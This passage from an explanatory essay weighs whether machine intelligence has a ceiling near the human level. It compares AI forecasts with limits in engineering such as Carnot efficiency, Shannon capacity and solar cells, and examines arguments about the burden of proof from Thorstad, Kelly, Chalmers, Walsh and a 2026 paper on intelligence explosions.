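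At 9%, the feedback is about 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. An outside boost that improves algorithms by 1% would lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The feedback more than doubles the effect of human effort, but it would die out without that effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that the figure has been rising and might soon pass the threshold.

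The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. With that figure and their other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. However, a recent surge in the use of AI for coding inside the companies raises the threshold, because it means that research effort has been growing faster than they assume. The calculation is too sensitive to these assumptions to show whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

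Passing the threshold would not guarantee an intelligence explosion in the broad sense. AI might improve at an accelerating rate on tasks whose answers are easy to check, including algorithm design, without improving as quickly at everything else.

### How many doublings are left?

Estimating how far an intelligence explosion could go requires estimating the ceiling. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model an explosion that runs on existing hardware until software reaches its effective limits. To estimate how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, they asked interviewees what improvements might be possible and to guess how large the gains could be, then had others review the results. Some guesses are for specific improvements, and others are for any further fundamental advances, which they added after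 a reviewer warned that omitting them would make the estimate too low.

In reply to a critic, one of the two conceded that these limits were "especially speculative" and that the allowance for unknown improvements was especially ungrounded. He also accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations. The Landauer limit gives a firm figure for conventional chips, but no comparable law exists for software, so the estimate of its limits is informed guesswork.

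An error in that guess about the limit would affect the size of an explosion more than its beginning. If the limit is a thousand times higher than expected, there is room for ten more doublings, or three more years of progress at the recent pace of tenfold growth a year. An error in r could mean the difference between the same thousandfold increase taking two years and taking several decades.

Measurements of current progress don't reveal the ceiling either. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now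 reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

These figures are evidence against a ceiling just above today's systems, at least for software tasks, but they are consistent with almost any higher ceiling. If time horizons follow an S-curve that levels off at 270 hours, only ten times the present figure, the doubling time today would be just 11% longer than with no ceiling. Measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect that difference, or the far smaller one that a ceiling at a million hours would produce.

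Even a shrinking doubling time would not show that growth is singular. If each generation improves by a larger factor than the one before, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth in steps of fixed length is never singular. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

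## How does a limit on intelligence differ from limits on other technologies?

Nobody knows how high the ceiling on machine intelligence is, but engineers know the limits of some other technologies to within a few percent. Those limits are a useful standard for judging claims about intelligence. Four questions apply to any claimed limit:

- Is the limited quantity clearly defined?
- Does the limit follow from accepted laws of nature or mathematics?
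- Do we know how far current technology is from it?
- Could a different design avoid it?

### Limits in engineering

Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light. Accelerating one kilogram to 90% of light speed takes at least 1.2 × 10^17 joules, accelerating it to 99% takes almost five times as much, and reaching light speed would take an infinite amount. The fastest spacecraft, the Parker Solar Probe, reaches 687,000 kilometers per hour as it passes the Sun (NASA, 2025). That is 0.06% of the speed of light, so a spacecraft could in principle go about 1,600 times faster. Even with this limit, a crew could travel far within a lifetime, because time passes more slowly aboard a fast ship. At 99.99% of light speed, they would age only 17 months on a journey of 100 light-years.

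A heat engine, such as a power station's turbine, turns heat into work as the heat flows from something hot to something cold. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures limit its efficiency. In modern terms, with both temperatures in kelvins:

efficiency ≤ 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

Between 600 and 300 kelvins, for example, the limit is 50%. An engine with an efficiency of 60% would take 100 joules from the hot side, produce 60 joules of work and release 40 joules to the cold side. An ideal engine running in reverse could use 50 of those 60 joules to return 100 joules to the hot side, taking the other 50 from the cold side. The hot side would be back where it started, and the remaining 10 joules of work would have come entirely from cooling the cold side. A ship could then cross the ocean without fuel by cooling the seawater, which the second law of thermodynamics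 forbids.

Mitsubishi Power (2021) describes a turbine that takes in gas at 1,650°C. With surroundings at 15°C, the maximum efficiency under Carnot's formula is 85%. A plant at Keadby in England set the record for gas-turbine plants in 2024, at 64.18% (Guinness World Records, *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*).

A fuel cell can beat that record because it produces electricity without first burning the fuel. DoITPoMS, a teaching website on materials science, explains that conventional plants turn fuel into heat, heat into motion and motion into electricity, and that Carnot's limit applies to the middle step. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) reports that a small fuel-cell plant in Germany has reached 74.2% efficiency. Engineers had regarded about 65% as the upper limit for thermal power plants. The new design passed that practical limit but is still subject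 to the theoretical one. *Thermodynamic comparison of fuel cells to the Carnot cycle* (2002) finds that an ideal fuel cell and an ideal heat engine driven by the same reaction have the same maximum efficiency.

In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how fast a noisy channel, such as a phone line or a radio link, can carry information with almost no errors:

bits per second ≤ B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A phone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon also proved that some codes come arbitrarily close to the limit, but engineers needed decades to find practical ones. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed less than 1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum.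 No code can beat a channel's limit, but engineers can raise the limit by changing the channel. Broadband, for example, uses much higher frequencies to send millions of bits per second over the same copper wires.

An ordinary solar cell has a single junction, so one material absorbs all the light. Photons with too little energy pass through it, and photons with more than enough lose the excess as heat. Silicon captures about 1.1 electronvolts per photon, so it loses more than half the energy of a 2.8-electronvolt blue photon. Because of these and other losses, a single-junction cell in ordinary sunlight can convert at most 33.7% of the energy it receives, even with the ideal material. Photonics Online's *Silicon-Based Multijunction Solar Cell Reaches Record Efficiency Of 36.1 Percent* puts the limit for silicon at 29.4%, and PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite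 tandem solar cell* reports a record of 28.13%.

Cells with more than one junction can pass the single-junction limit, because each layer absorbs the part of the spectrum it converts best. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) announced a two-layer cell with an efficiency of 35.5%, and gave the limit for cells of this type as 43%. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISE has reached 47.6% with four layers, but it used sunlight concentrated 665-fold, which raises the limit for any solar cell.

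| Technology | Limit | Best so far | Share of the limit | Can another design avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Speed of light | 687,000 km/h | 0.06% | No |
| Gas turbine at 1,650°C | 85% efficiency | 64% | About three-quarters | Not at the same temperatures |
| Code for a noisy channel | Shannon's capacity | Under 1% more power than the minimum, in simulation | About 99%, measured by power | Not on the same channel |
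| Single-junction silicon cell | 29.4% efficiency | 28.1% | 96% | Yes, by adding layers |

### The same questions about intelligence

Solar engineers agree on what they are measuring. The *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* from NLR, a US national laboratory, goes back to 1976 and includes only results that a recognized independent laboratory has confirmed. The cells must be tested at 25°C under light with a standard mix of wavelengths.

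Intelligence has no comparable unit. IQ scores rank people against each other, so they can't measure anything far beyond the human range. By definition, about one person in eight billion has an IQ of 195 or more. An IQ of 300 would be far rarer, but the number wouldn't tell us what a machine with that score could do. Ord points out that researchers would also have to agree on how to weight different capabilities before they could rank all AI systems on one scale. If one system is better at mathematics and another at negotiation, the weights determine which counts as more intelligent. The universal intelligence measure supplies weights, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine.

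Some limits on intelligent systems follow from laws as firm as Carnot's. The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and Turing's theorem is mathematical. But Carnot's formula limits what a power company wants, which is electricity from a given amount of fuel. The Landauer limit applies to erased bits, and no known law relates erased bits to intelligence. Shannon also proved that engineers could approach his limit, whereas nobody has shown that a real computer could come near the limits Lloyd calculated.

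The distance to the physical limits is known, but the distance to a limit on intelligence is not. An AI chip performs about one eighty-millionth of the operations that the Landauer limit would allow with the same power, so it is much further from that limit than a spacecraft is from the speed of light. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that people are at or close to a limit on intelligence, but also little reason to think it must be far above them.

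Walsh suggests that intelligence may have limits that arise from complexity rather than directly from physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. The estimate comes from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates. But if that correlation holds, a bigger brain could handle more relationships, so Dunbar's number applies only to brains of a particular size. Walsh also accepts that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than the biological limits on brains. His caution about how high the limits are is reasonable where nobody can measure how much improvement is possible, but chess and the mathematical results of 2026 show that people were well below the limit in at least some fields.

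Some limits on intelligence apply only to one kind of design. A different kind of system might outperform the best possible neural network on the best possible silicon chip, just as a different kind of solar cell might outperform a perfect single-junction cell. But no design could avoid the limit set by Turing's theorem.

### Can intelligence find its way around limits?

Another difference, according to proponents, is that a more intelligent AI might help design the next one, whereas a faster spacecraft doesn't help anyone design the next spacecraft.

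Other technologies have had weaker forms of this feedback. Early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and toolmakers used precise lathes to make parts for more precise ones. But people still had to think of the improvements to engines and lathes, whereas an AI system could supply ideas for improving AI.

Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself, and that people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general. The distinction is good, but his evidence dates from about 2016. Since then, the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have become better at improving its own code, though not its language model.

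Feedback of this kind can help with practical limits but not with firm ones. Engineers can add only 1.3 percentage points to the record efficiency of a single-junction silicon cell in ordinary sunlight, however clever they are. They gained much more by thinking of adding a second layer. Intelligence therefore helps most in getting around limits when current designs perform far below what physics allows, as today's chips do.

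### What birds and brains prove

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane. Brains likewise show that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence, so no law of physics forbids it.

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the intricacy of the brain is almost no evidence that AI must be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even when a crude one would work. In the 1890s a doubter could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soared for long distances without flapping. Inventors built working planes without understanding all of them, and planes have still never matched the energy efficiency of birds. The inventors succeeded at about the time when engines came to produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle does. Kokotajlo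 had guessed this before an assistant collected figures on early engines, and the figures fitted the guess.

Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence and would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. Some would probably be less encouraging. For example, no machine can yet copy itself completely from simple nutrients, which bacteria do all the time.

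An existence proof shows only that what already exists is possible. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made this point against the flying machine in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*: "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." A person weighs more than any living bird that flies, and the machine would also have to lift its own weight. Newcomb's logic was correct, although people flew soon afterwards.

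By the same logic, skeptics can't use nature as evidence of a ceiling. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, and a jumbo jet can take off at about 400 tonnes. Nobody could have worked out from the weights of birds whether such an aircraft was possible. Human brains likewise show what about 1.4 kilograms of tissue can do with 20 watts, not what a larger machine could do with more power. Proponents can extend the proof slightly by combining it with what is known about computers. If a machine matched the best human scientist, running it on faster hardware would give the same quality of thought at a speed no person could reach. Any claim that machines could go further than this needs a separate argument.

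### Every technology levels off

Skeptics can argue that growth in intelligence would slow even without a special ceiling, because growth in every other technology eventually has. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who grew up with predictions of domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, none of which came true. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. GE says raising power plant efficiency by 1% normally takes ten years of development.

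This record is good evidence that AI progress will level off too, most likely on some kind of S-curve, but much weaker evidence about where. Airliners stopped getting faster at roughly eight times the speed of the fastest birds in level flight. Faster airliners were physically possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but it burned too much fuel and few routes could support it. Domed cities probably failed because hardly anyone wanted to pay for one. A skeptic who expects AI to level off near the human level has to identify something that would stop it there.

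Progress can also level off in one design and continue in another. The first commercial power station, which opened in New York in 1882, was about 2.5% efficient. By 2024 the record had risen to 64.18%, an average gain of more than four percentage points a decade, so progress had slowed considerably, judging by GE's figure. The fuel-cell plant then raised the record by ten percentage points in 16 months. That plant fits in a shipping container, whereas Keadby produces around 850 megawatts, so it is not yet clear whether the new design can replace the old one.

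A slowdown in today's neural networks could be temporary, or it could be permanent if nobody found a better design. Other technologies have had both kinds of slowdown.

### Newcomb's mistake

Newcomb's argument was better than its reputation as a cautionary example of declaring things impossible. *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) starts from a sound law of geometry. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Suppose a one-gram model has wings that can lift four grams. At double the size, it weighs eight grams and can lift 16. At four times the size, it weighs 64 grams and can lift 64, which leaves nothing for a passenger. Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

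Newcomb took up the subject again in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, after Langley's aircraft had failed a trial in October 1903. He thought it was as certain as any physical fact that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's verdict.

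Newcomb's geometry was right, but his conclusion depended on assumptions about the design:

- **Proportions.** The law applies to two machines of the same shape. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that inventors could avoid it by changing the shape, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb conceded this, but asked how anyone would combine their forces.
- **Speed.** Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size can carry the same share of its weight by flying 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed could provide the lift, but he thought that a fast machine could never land safely.
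- **Materials and engines.** He thought a machine that could carry a person would need a new metal or a new force, and considered only steam and electric power. The Wrights stretched cloth over a wooden frame, braced it with wire and used a gasoline engine.

He also relied on past failures, arguing that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover a new method. The hardness assumptions that AI refuted in October 2026 had also rested largely on past failures.

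Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines of any design, because no machine can keep giving out more energy than it takes in, whether it contains wheels, magnets or water. The second law of thermodynamics similarly rules out every engine that runs only by cooling its surroundings. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion, and no one has built such a machine since.

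This comparison suggests testing a skeptic's argument about AI by checking whether it still holds when the design changes. Dettmers's hardware wall depends on how digital chips store and move data, so it resembles Newcomb's argument. The speed of light and the halting problem would restrict any computer, so arguments from them resemble the case against perpetual motion. These general arguments don't put the ceiling near the human level, and the arguments that might are usually about particular designs.

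Newcomb's essays also contain a warning for proponents. He rejected the reply "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible," because past success with some problems doesn't guarantee success with others. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Newcomb correctly thought this was as hopeless as trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite.

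### Could a machine be larger than a person?

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Garfinkel and colleagues, parodies arguments against human-level AI by replacing intelligence with size. It gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Ships and cranes are larger than humans, so the arguments must be flawed. If a skeptic's argument about intelligence has the same form, it is flawed too, because it would also prove that no machine could be larger than a human.

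One of the seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. This is partly right, because a tall, thin person may be larger than a short, heavy one by height and smaller by weight. But a container ship is larger than both by any measure. Skeptics make the same mistake if they conclude from the lack of an exact definition of intelligence that superintelligence is impossible. The lack of a definition matters more when measures give different results, as they do for AI systems that prove famous theorems but fall short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary research.

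Another argument, that humans and machines together will always be larger than machines alone, is true but irrelevant to how large the machines can be. It isn't always true of intelligence, because a grandmaster who overrules a chess engine will usually make it play worse.

The parody also brings in quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem, which have no evident bearing on size. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem without explaining how it relates to intelligence. It is less fair to Lucas and Penrose, who proposed a connection, although their argument fails for a different reason. Another of the parody's arguments attributes belief in large machines to people's psychology. Some people may believe in superintelligence out of fear or hope, but that doesn't affect whether machines can achieve it.

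Skeptical arguments about cost and difficulty are still reasonable when applied to size. Someone who says that buildings won't keep getting taller at an accelerating rate, because each extra floor is harder to add, is probably right. The Burj Khalifa, which opened in 2010, is only about half a mile high. Thorstad's arguments against sustained fast growth have the same form, so the parody doesn't refute them. A footnote in the parody distinguishes calling something impossible from calling it unlikely to happen soon.

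Size is also an imperfect analogy for intelligence. Bolting two machines together makes a larger machine, but two average chess players who consult each other do not play as well as a grandmaster. People also already knew of animals larger than themselves, such as whales and elephants, but nobody knows of an animal more intelligent than people. The parody shows that certain arguments against superintelligence are bad, but a skeptic can agree and still doubt superintelligence for other reasons.

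A later parody avoids part of this problem by choosing a mental task. Gwern Branwen used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to generate *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, which gives 16 categories of reasons why no machine will ever solve the puzzle faster than a human. In 2025, a robot built by Purdue University students solved one in about a tenth of a second, while the fastest people take about three seconds. But the cube is an unusually simple case, because mathematicians have proved that no position needs more than 20 moves. Most tasks that skeptics and proponents disagree about have no known optimum.

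## Who bears the burden of proof?

Nobody has shown that intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level, or that machines will go far beyond that level. Proponents and skeptics of vastly superhuman AI therefore often argue about which side has to prove its case, and what to believe until it does.

### Courts and inquiries

A criminal court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive, so it needs a rule about which side loses when that happens. In most countries, the prosecution loses. Jurors who think a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, because the rule exists to prevent wrongful convictions, not to describe what probably happened.

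In an inquiry, people can give a claim a probability, such as 80%, without deciding whether it is true. The burden of proof is then the amount of evidence a claim needs to become believable, which depends on how plausible it was to begin with. If a skeptic claims that the ceiling on intelligence is near and a proponent claims that it is far away, both bear a burden of proof. Someone who claims neither can wait for evidence before taking a position.

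Treating one side's failure to prove its claim as proof of the opposite claim is an argument from ignorance. For example, it is a mistake to argue that intelligence will keep growing because nobody has shown a limit, or that it won't because nobody has shown that it can.

Failing to find something is evidence against it if the search would probably have found it. Suppose you think it is 50% likely that AI has a ceiling close to its present level. If a test would reveal such a ceiling nine times out of ten and it finds nothing, the probability falls to 9%. If the test would reveal it only one time in twenty, the probability falls to 49%. Measurements of AI progress are mostly weak tests like the second, since even a ceiling ten times above today's systems would hardly have slowed progress yet. For the same reason, the lack of an intelligence explosion so far is little evidence against one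 that would begin only when AI can do most AI research.

### Thorstad on extraordinary claims

Thorstad puts the burden on proponents because they predict sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that its prior probability, before anyone looks at the specific evidence, is low. He thinks proponents therefore owe "many excellent reasons" to believe that such growth will happen. Showing that it is physically possible, that the evidence doesn't rule it out or that a few considerations favor it would not be enough, in his view.

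The logic is sound, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That evidence would raise the claim's probability from 0.1% to about 1%, or from 10% to about 53%. Two people with different priors can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to believe the claim.

It is hard to say how low the prior should be. Thorstad (2022) cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which more than half gave a weak form of the intelligence explosion argument a probability above 40%. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of researchers in a 2023 survey gave an intelligence explosion at least an even chance. These answers make the claim look less extraordinary, but the arguments Thorstad disputes may have persuaded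 the researchers. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI.

History doesn't settle the prior either. The world economy's growth has sped up over thousands of years, so someone who starts from that record might not be surprised by further acceleration. But someone who starts from the past 50 years, when growth was roughly steady, would be very surprised. Thorstad seems to have become slightly less confident. In the working paper, he recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis and said that its falsity should be uncontroversial. In the published version, he recommends "low credence" and adds that others may disagree.

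There is also a risk of counting the same doubts twice. Thorstad lists the extraordinary nature of the claim as one reason for skepticism, and diminishing returns and bottlenecks as others. But if fast growth has a low prior because it usually runs into diminishing returns and bottlenecks, that prior already partly accounts for them, and they shouldn't count again in full.

The philosopher Dan Williams accepts the principle about extraordinary claims but gives an example of a low estimate that turned out badly. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Someone who had said 50% would have given that result about 22 times the probability the group did, so trust in that person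 relative to the group should rise by the same factor. One question can't show much, though, especially one that people remember because the answer was so surprising.

The burden of proof that Thorstad sets also applies only to predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude. A proponent needs less evidence to predict that AI will outdo people in most fields, or that it will speed up research tenfold for a few years. Thorstad says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

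### Kelly asks why the limit couldn't be us

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, also puts the burden on proponents. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), he lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and finds no evidence for any of them, including the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit. He argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as scientists know, so reason is probably finite too. He then asks what evidence there is that "the limit is not us", or not just a short distance above us.

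This is a good objection to anyone who expects infinite intelligence, but few proponents do, and superintelligence doesn't require it. The question about people being the limit is weaker, because Kelly gives no reason to think that they are. A skeptic who relied on it would be arguing from ignorance. If anything, his analogy suggests that the limit is far above us, since physical quantities can be finite and still extend very far beyond the human scale. Light travels about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter, and the center of the Sun is about 50,000 times as hot as a human body, measured in kelvins.

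Kelly also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. If he is right, calling humans the maximum is just as meaningless. He would have to show that humans are the maximum on each dimension separately, and he accepts that calculators and search engines already exceed people on some. In mathematics, AI has now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations, which is the kind of evidence he asked for.

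### Chalmers asks what would stop it

Chalmers puts the burden on opponents by adding the condition "absent defeaters" to his premises. An opponent has to name either a defeater (such as a ban) or a structural obstacle (such as a ceiling near the human level), and then argue that it exists. This at least makes objections specific enough to examine.

The demand that opponents name an obstacle is fair only if there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion when nothing interferes. Thorstad thinks Chalmers hasn't given such a reason, because the comparison between Turing and an average person doesn't show what would happen over many rounds of self-improvement. If Thorstad is right, opponents don't yet have to name an obstacle.

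Walsh finds a similar gap in the argument that the human level is a tipping point because only people are intelligent enough to design new intelligence. The argument assumes that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the process of self-improvement, which is what proponents need to show. AI now does a growing share of AI research, which partly supports the assumption but doesn't show how far self-improvement can go.

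People can also have good reason to expect an obstacle they cannot name. An experienced builder may be confident that a large project will run late but not know whether the weather, a supplier or a permit will cause the delay. A skeptic can likewise expect something to stop the growth of AI because something has stopped every other kind of growth, though that record doesn't support a limit near the human level.

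### Can ignorance supply a number?

Walsh rejects both defaults because he sees no good reason to put the limit either near human intelligence or far above it. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace.

One way to put a number on Walsh's position is to assume that the ceiling lies between the level of the best human and 10^40 times that level, with each of the 40 orders of magnitude equally likely. The chance that the ceiling is within one order of magnitude of the best human is then 1/40, or 2.5%.

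The 2.5% that seems to count against skeptics comes from the choice of scale, not from any evidence about ceilings. One could equally well spread belief evenly over the multiple itself, so that a ceiling between 1 and 2 times the human level is as likely as one between 1,000,001 and 1,000,002 times. Or one could ask what share of the ceiling the best human reaches, and treat every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. A ceiling within one order of magnitude would then have a 90% probability, because it means a share of at least 10%.

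| Belief spread evenly over | Chance that the ceiling is at most ten times the best human level |
|---|---|
| The ceiling as a multiple of the best human level, from 1 to 10^40 | About 10^(−39) |
| Orders of magnitude above the best human, from 0 to 40 | 2.5% |
| The best human's share of the ceiling, from 0 to 100% | 90% |

All three rows are attempts to express the same ignorance. In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand used puzzles like this to show that "treat every possibility as equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to divide the possibilities.

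The result also depends on the width of the range. The middle row would give 10% if the range were 10 orders of magnitude instead of 40, and 1% if it were 100. Forty is roughly the gap in operations per second between a brain and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is about 36 orders of magnitude using the middle estimate for the brain. But nobody knows how much intelligence each tenfold increase in operations per second would add.

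Evidence can sometimes favor one way of spreading belief over another. AlphaGo Zero had odds of about 4,000 to 1 against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. On the scale of playing strength used for Elo ratings, the ceiling for Go is therefore at least 3.6 orders of magnitude above the older program. Someone who spread belief about the ceiling evenly over the 40 orders of magnitude above that program would have given a ceiling at least that high a 91% chance. Someone who spread belief evenly over the program's strength as a fraction of the ceiling would have given it one chance in 4,000. Go strongly favors the first person, but tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly, would favor the second. Neither game can show which scale suits intelligence in general.

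A skeptic who cites the 90% as evidence of a nearby ceiling first has to defend the scale behind that number, and so does a proponent who cites the 2.5% as evidence of a distant one.

### What each side has to show

The burden differs for each of the four claims that people make when they say intelligence has a limit.

Skeptics have met the burden of showing that some ceiling exists. A proponent who claimed that finite matter and energy could produce infinite intelligence would have to show that well-tested physics is wrong.

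Skeptics who say that the ceiling is near the human level also carry the burden of proof, and they haven't met it. Their failure doesn't show that the ceiling is a million times higher, and proponents who say so need evidence too. The results in chess, Go and mathematics show that it was possible to do better than the best people in those fields. In fields such as diplomacy or raising children, where nobody can measure how much better anyone could do, there is little evidence either way, and Walsh's position seems the most reasonable.

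Anyone who says that machines cannot match human intelligence has to identify something that brains do and no machine could. Lucas and Penrose accepted this burden and proposed mathematical insight, though their argument fails. Kelly proposes speed. He points out that all general-purpose computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, and concludes that a machine would need something like living tissue to think in a very human way in real time. He adds that making such tissue would be so expensive that it would be cheaper to make a person. He is right that equivalence in principle doesn't guarantee equal speed. But his argument would show at most that machines will think differently from people, and chess engines beat people even though they think very differently.

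Neither side gets the benefit of the doubt on whether progress will be slow, because "slow" and "fast" are both forecasts. Someone who expects the recent pace to continue has the least to explain, and that pace is already fast. A skeptic who expects it to drop soon has to give a reason, and so does a proponent who expects it to multiply. Thorstad's arguments about diminishing returns and bottlenecks are a serious attempt to give the skeptic's reason, at least over the long run.

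### The September 2026 paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously, and they aim for a lower standard of proof than Thorstad's. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that the signatories wrote in a personal capacity.

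Their evidence includes the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also cite estimates of the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

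Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of returns rely on limited data and simple models. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would delay progress. They say the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. None of the main obstacles they discuss is a ceiling on intelligence.

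Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. This falls far short of Thorstad's standard, since he says explicitly that the evidence must do more than leave such growth open. But Chan and colleagues are mainly asking governments to prepare for an explosion, which doesn't require believing that one will happen.

The futurist Ramez Naam had published a skeptical case the day before, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes him as arguing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that research has diminishing returns, that faster progress will therefore take exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet of acceleration.

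The last of these soon came into dispute. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Smith cautions that METR used non-public data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. He also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has sped up but find that each gain takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

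The two sides can thus accept much of the same data and draw different conclusions from it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University policy research center, warns that new data may not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off, because experts who disagree about this make different assumptions about how AI research works. An extreme intelligence explosion might therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If so, a government that waits for one side to prove its case may not get an answer in time.

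### Do high stakes lower the burden?

Someone who insures a house doesn't have to believe that it will burn down. The insurance is worth buying if the possible loss is large enough compared with the price. The same reasoning gives a rule for precautions in general:

take the precaution if p > C / (e × L)

- p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution.
- C is the cost of the precaution.
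- e is the chance that the precaution would prevent the disaster.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens.

A precaution that costs 1 unit and has a one in ten chance of preventing a 1,000-unit loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1%. If the loss would be 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Higher stakes therefore reduce how much evidence is needed to justify acting, but they are not evidence that the disaster will happen.

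This makes it harder for a skeptic to oppose precautions. Suppose the skeptic is 90% sure that a ceiling near the human level will prevent any disaster, and puts the chance of disaster at 20% if there is no such ceiling. The overall risk is then 2%, above the 1% threshold. So the skeptic could be right to expect a ceiling and still be wrong to oppose the precaution. Williams, who leans towards skepticism, reaches a similar conclusion. He knows of no conclusive argument for his side, so he thinks the chance that it is wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

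One objection is that the rule can justify almost any precaution. If someone imagines a loss a trillion times the cost of a precaution, even a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss would justify taking it, and nobody can tell whether the true chance is one in a billion or one in a quadrillion. The decision then depends on the size of the imagined disaster instead of on evidence. This objection is strong against arguments that rely on such tiny probabilities, but weaker when people who have studied the question put the risk at several percent or more. Those estimates also need scrutiny.

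Another objection is that precautions can also do serious harm. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so slowing AI down could cause deaths. They also warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to hold back every company except its favorite. Attention and money also have other uses, and Thorstad notes that belief in a coming singularity helped move charitable giving away from global health and development. All of this belongs in C, and if C were 20 units instead of 1, the threshold in the example would rise from 1% to 20%.

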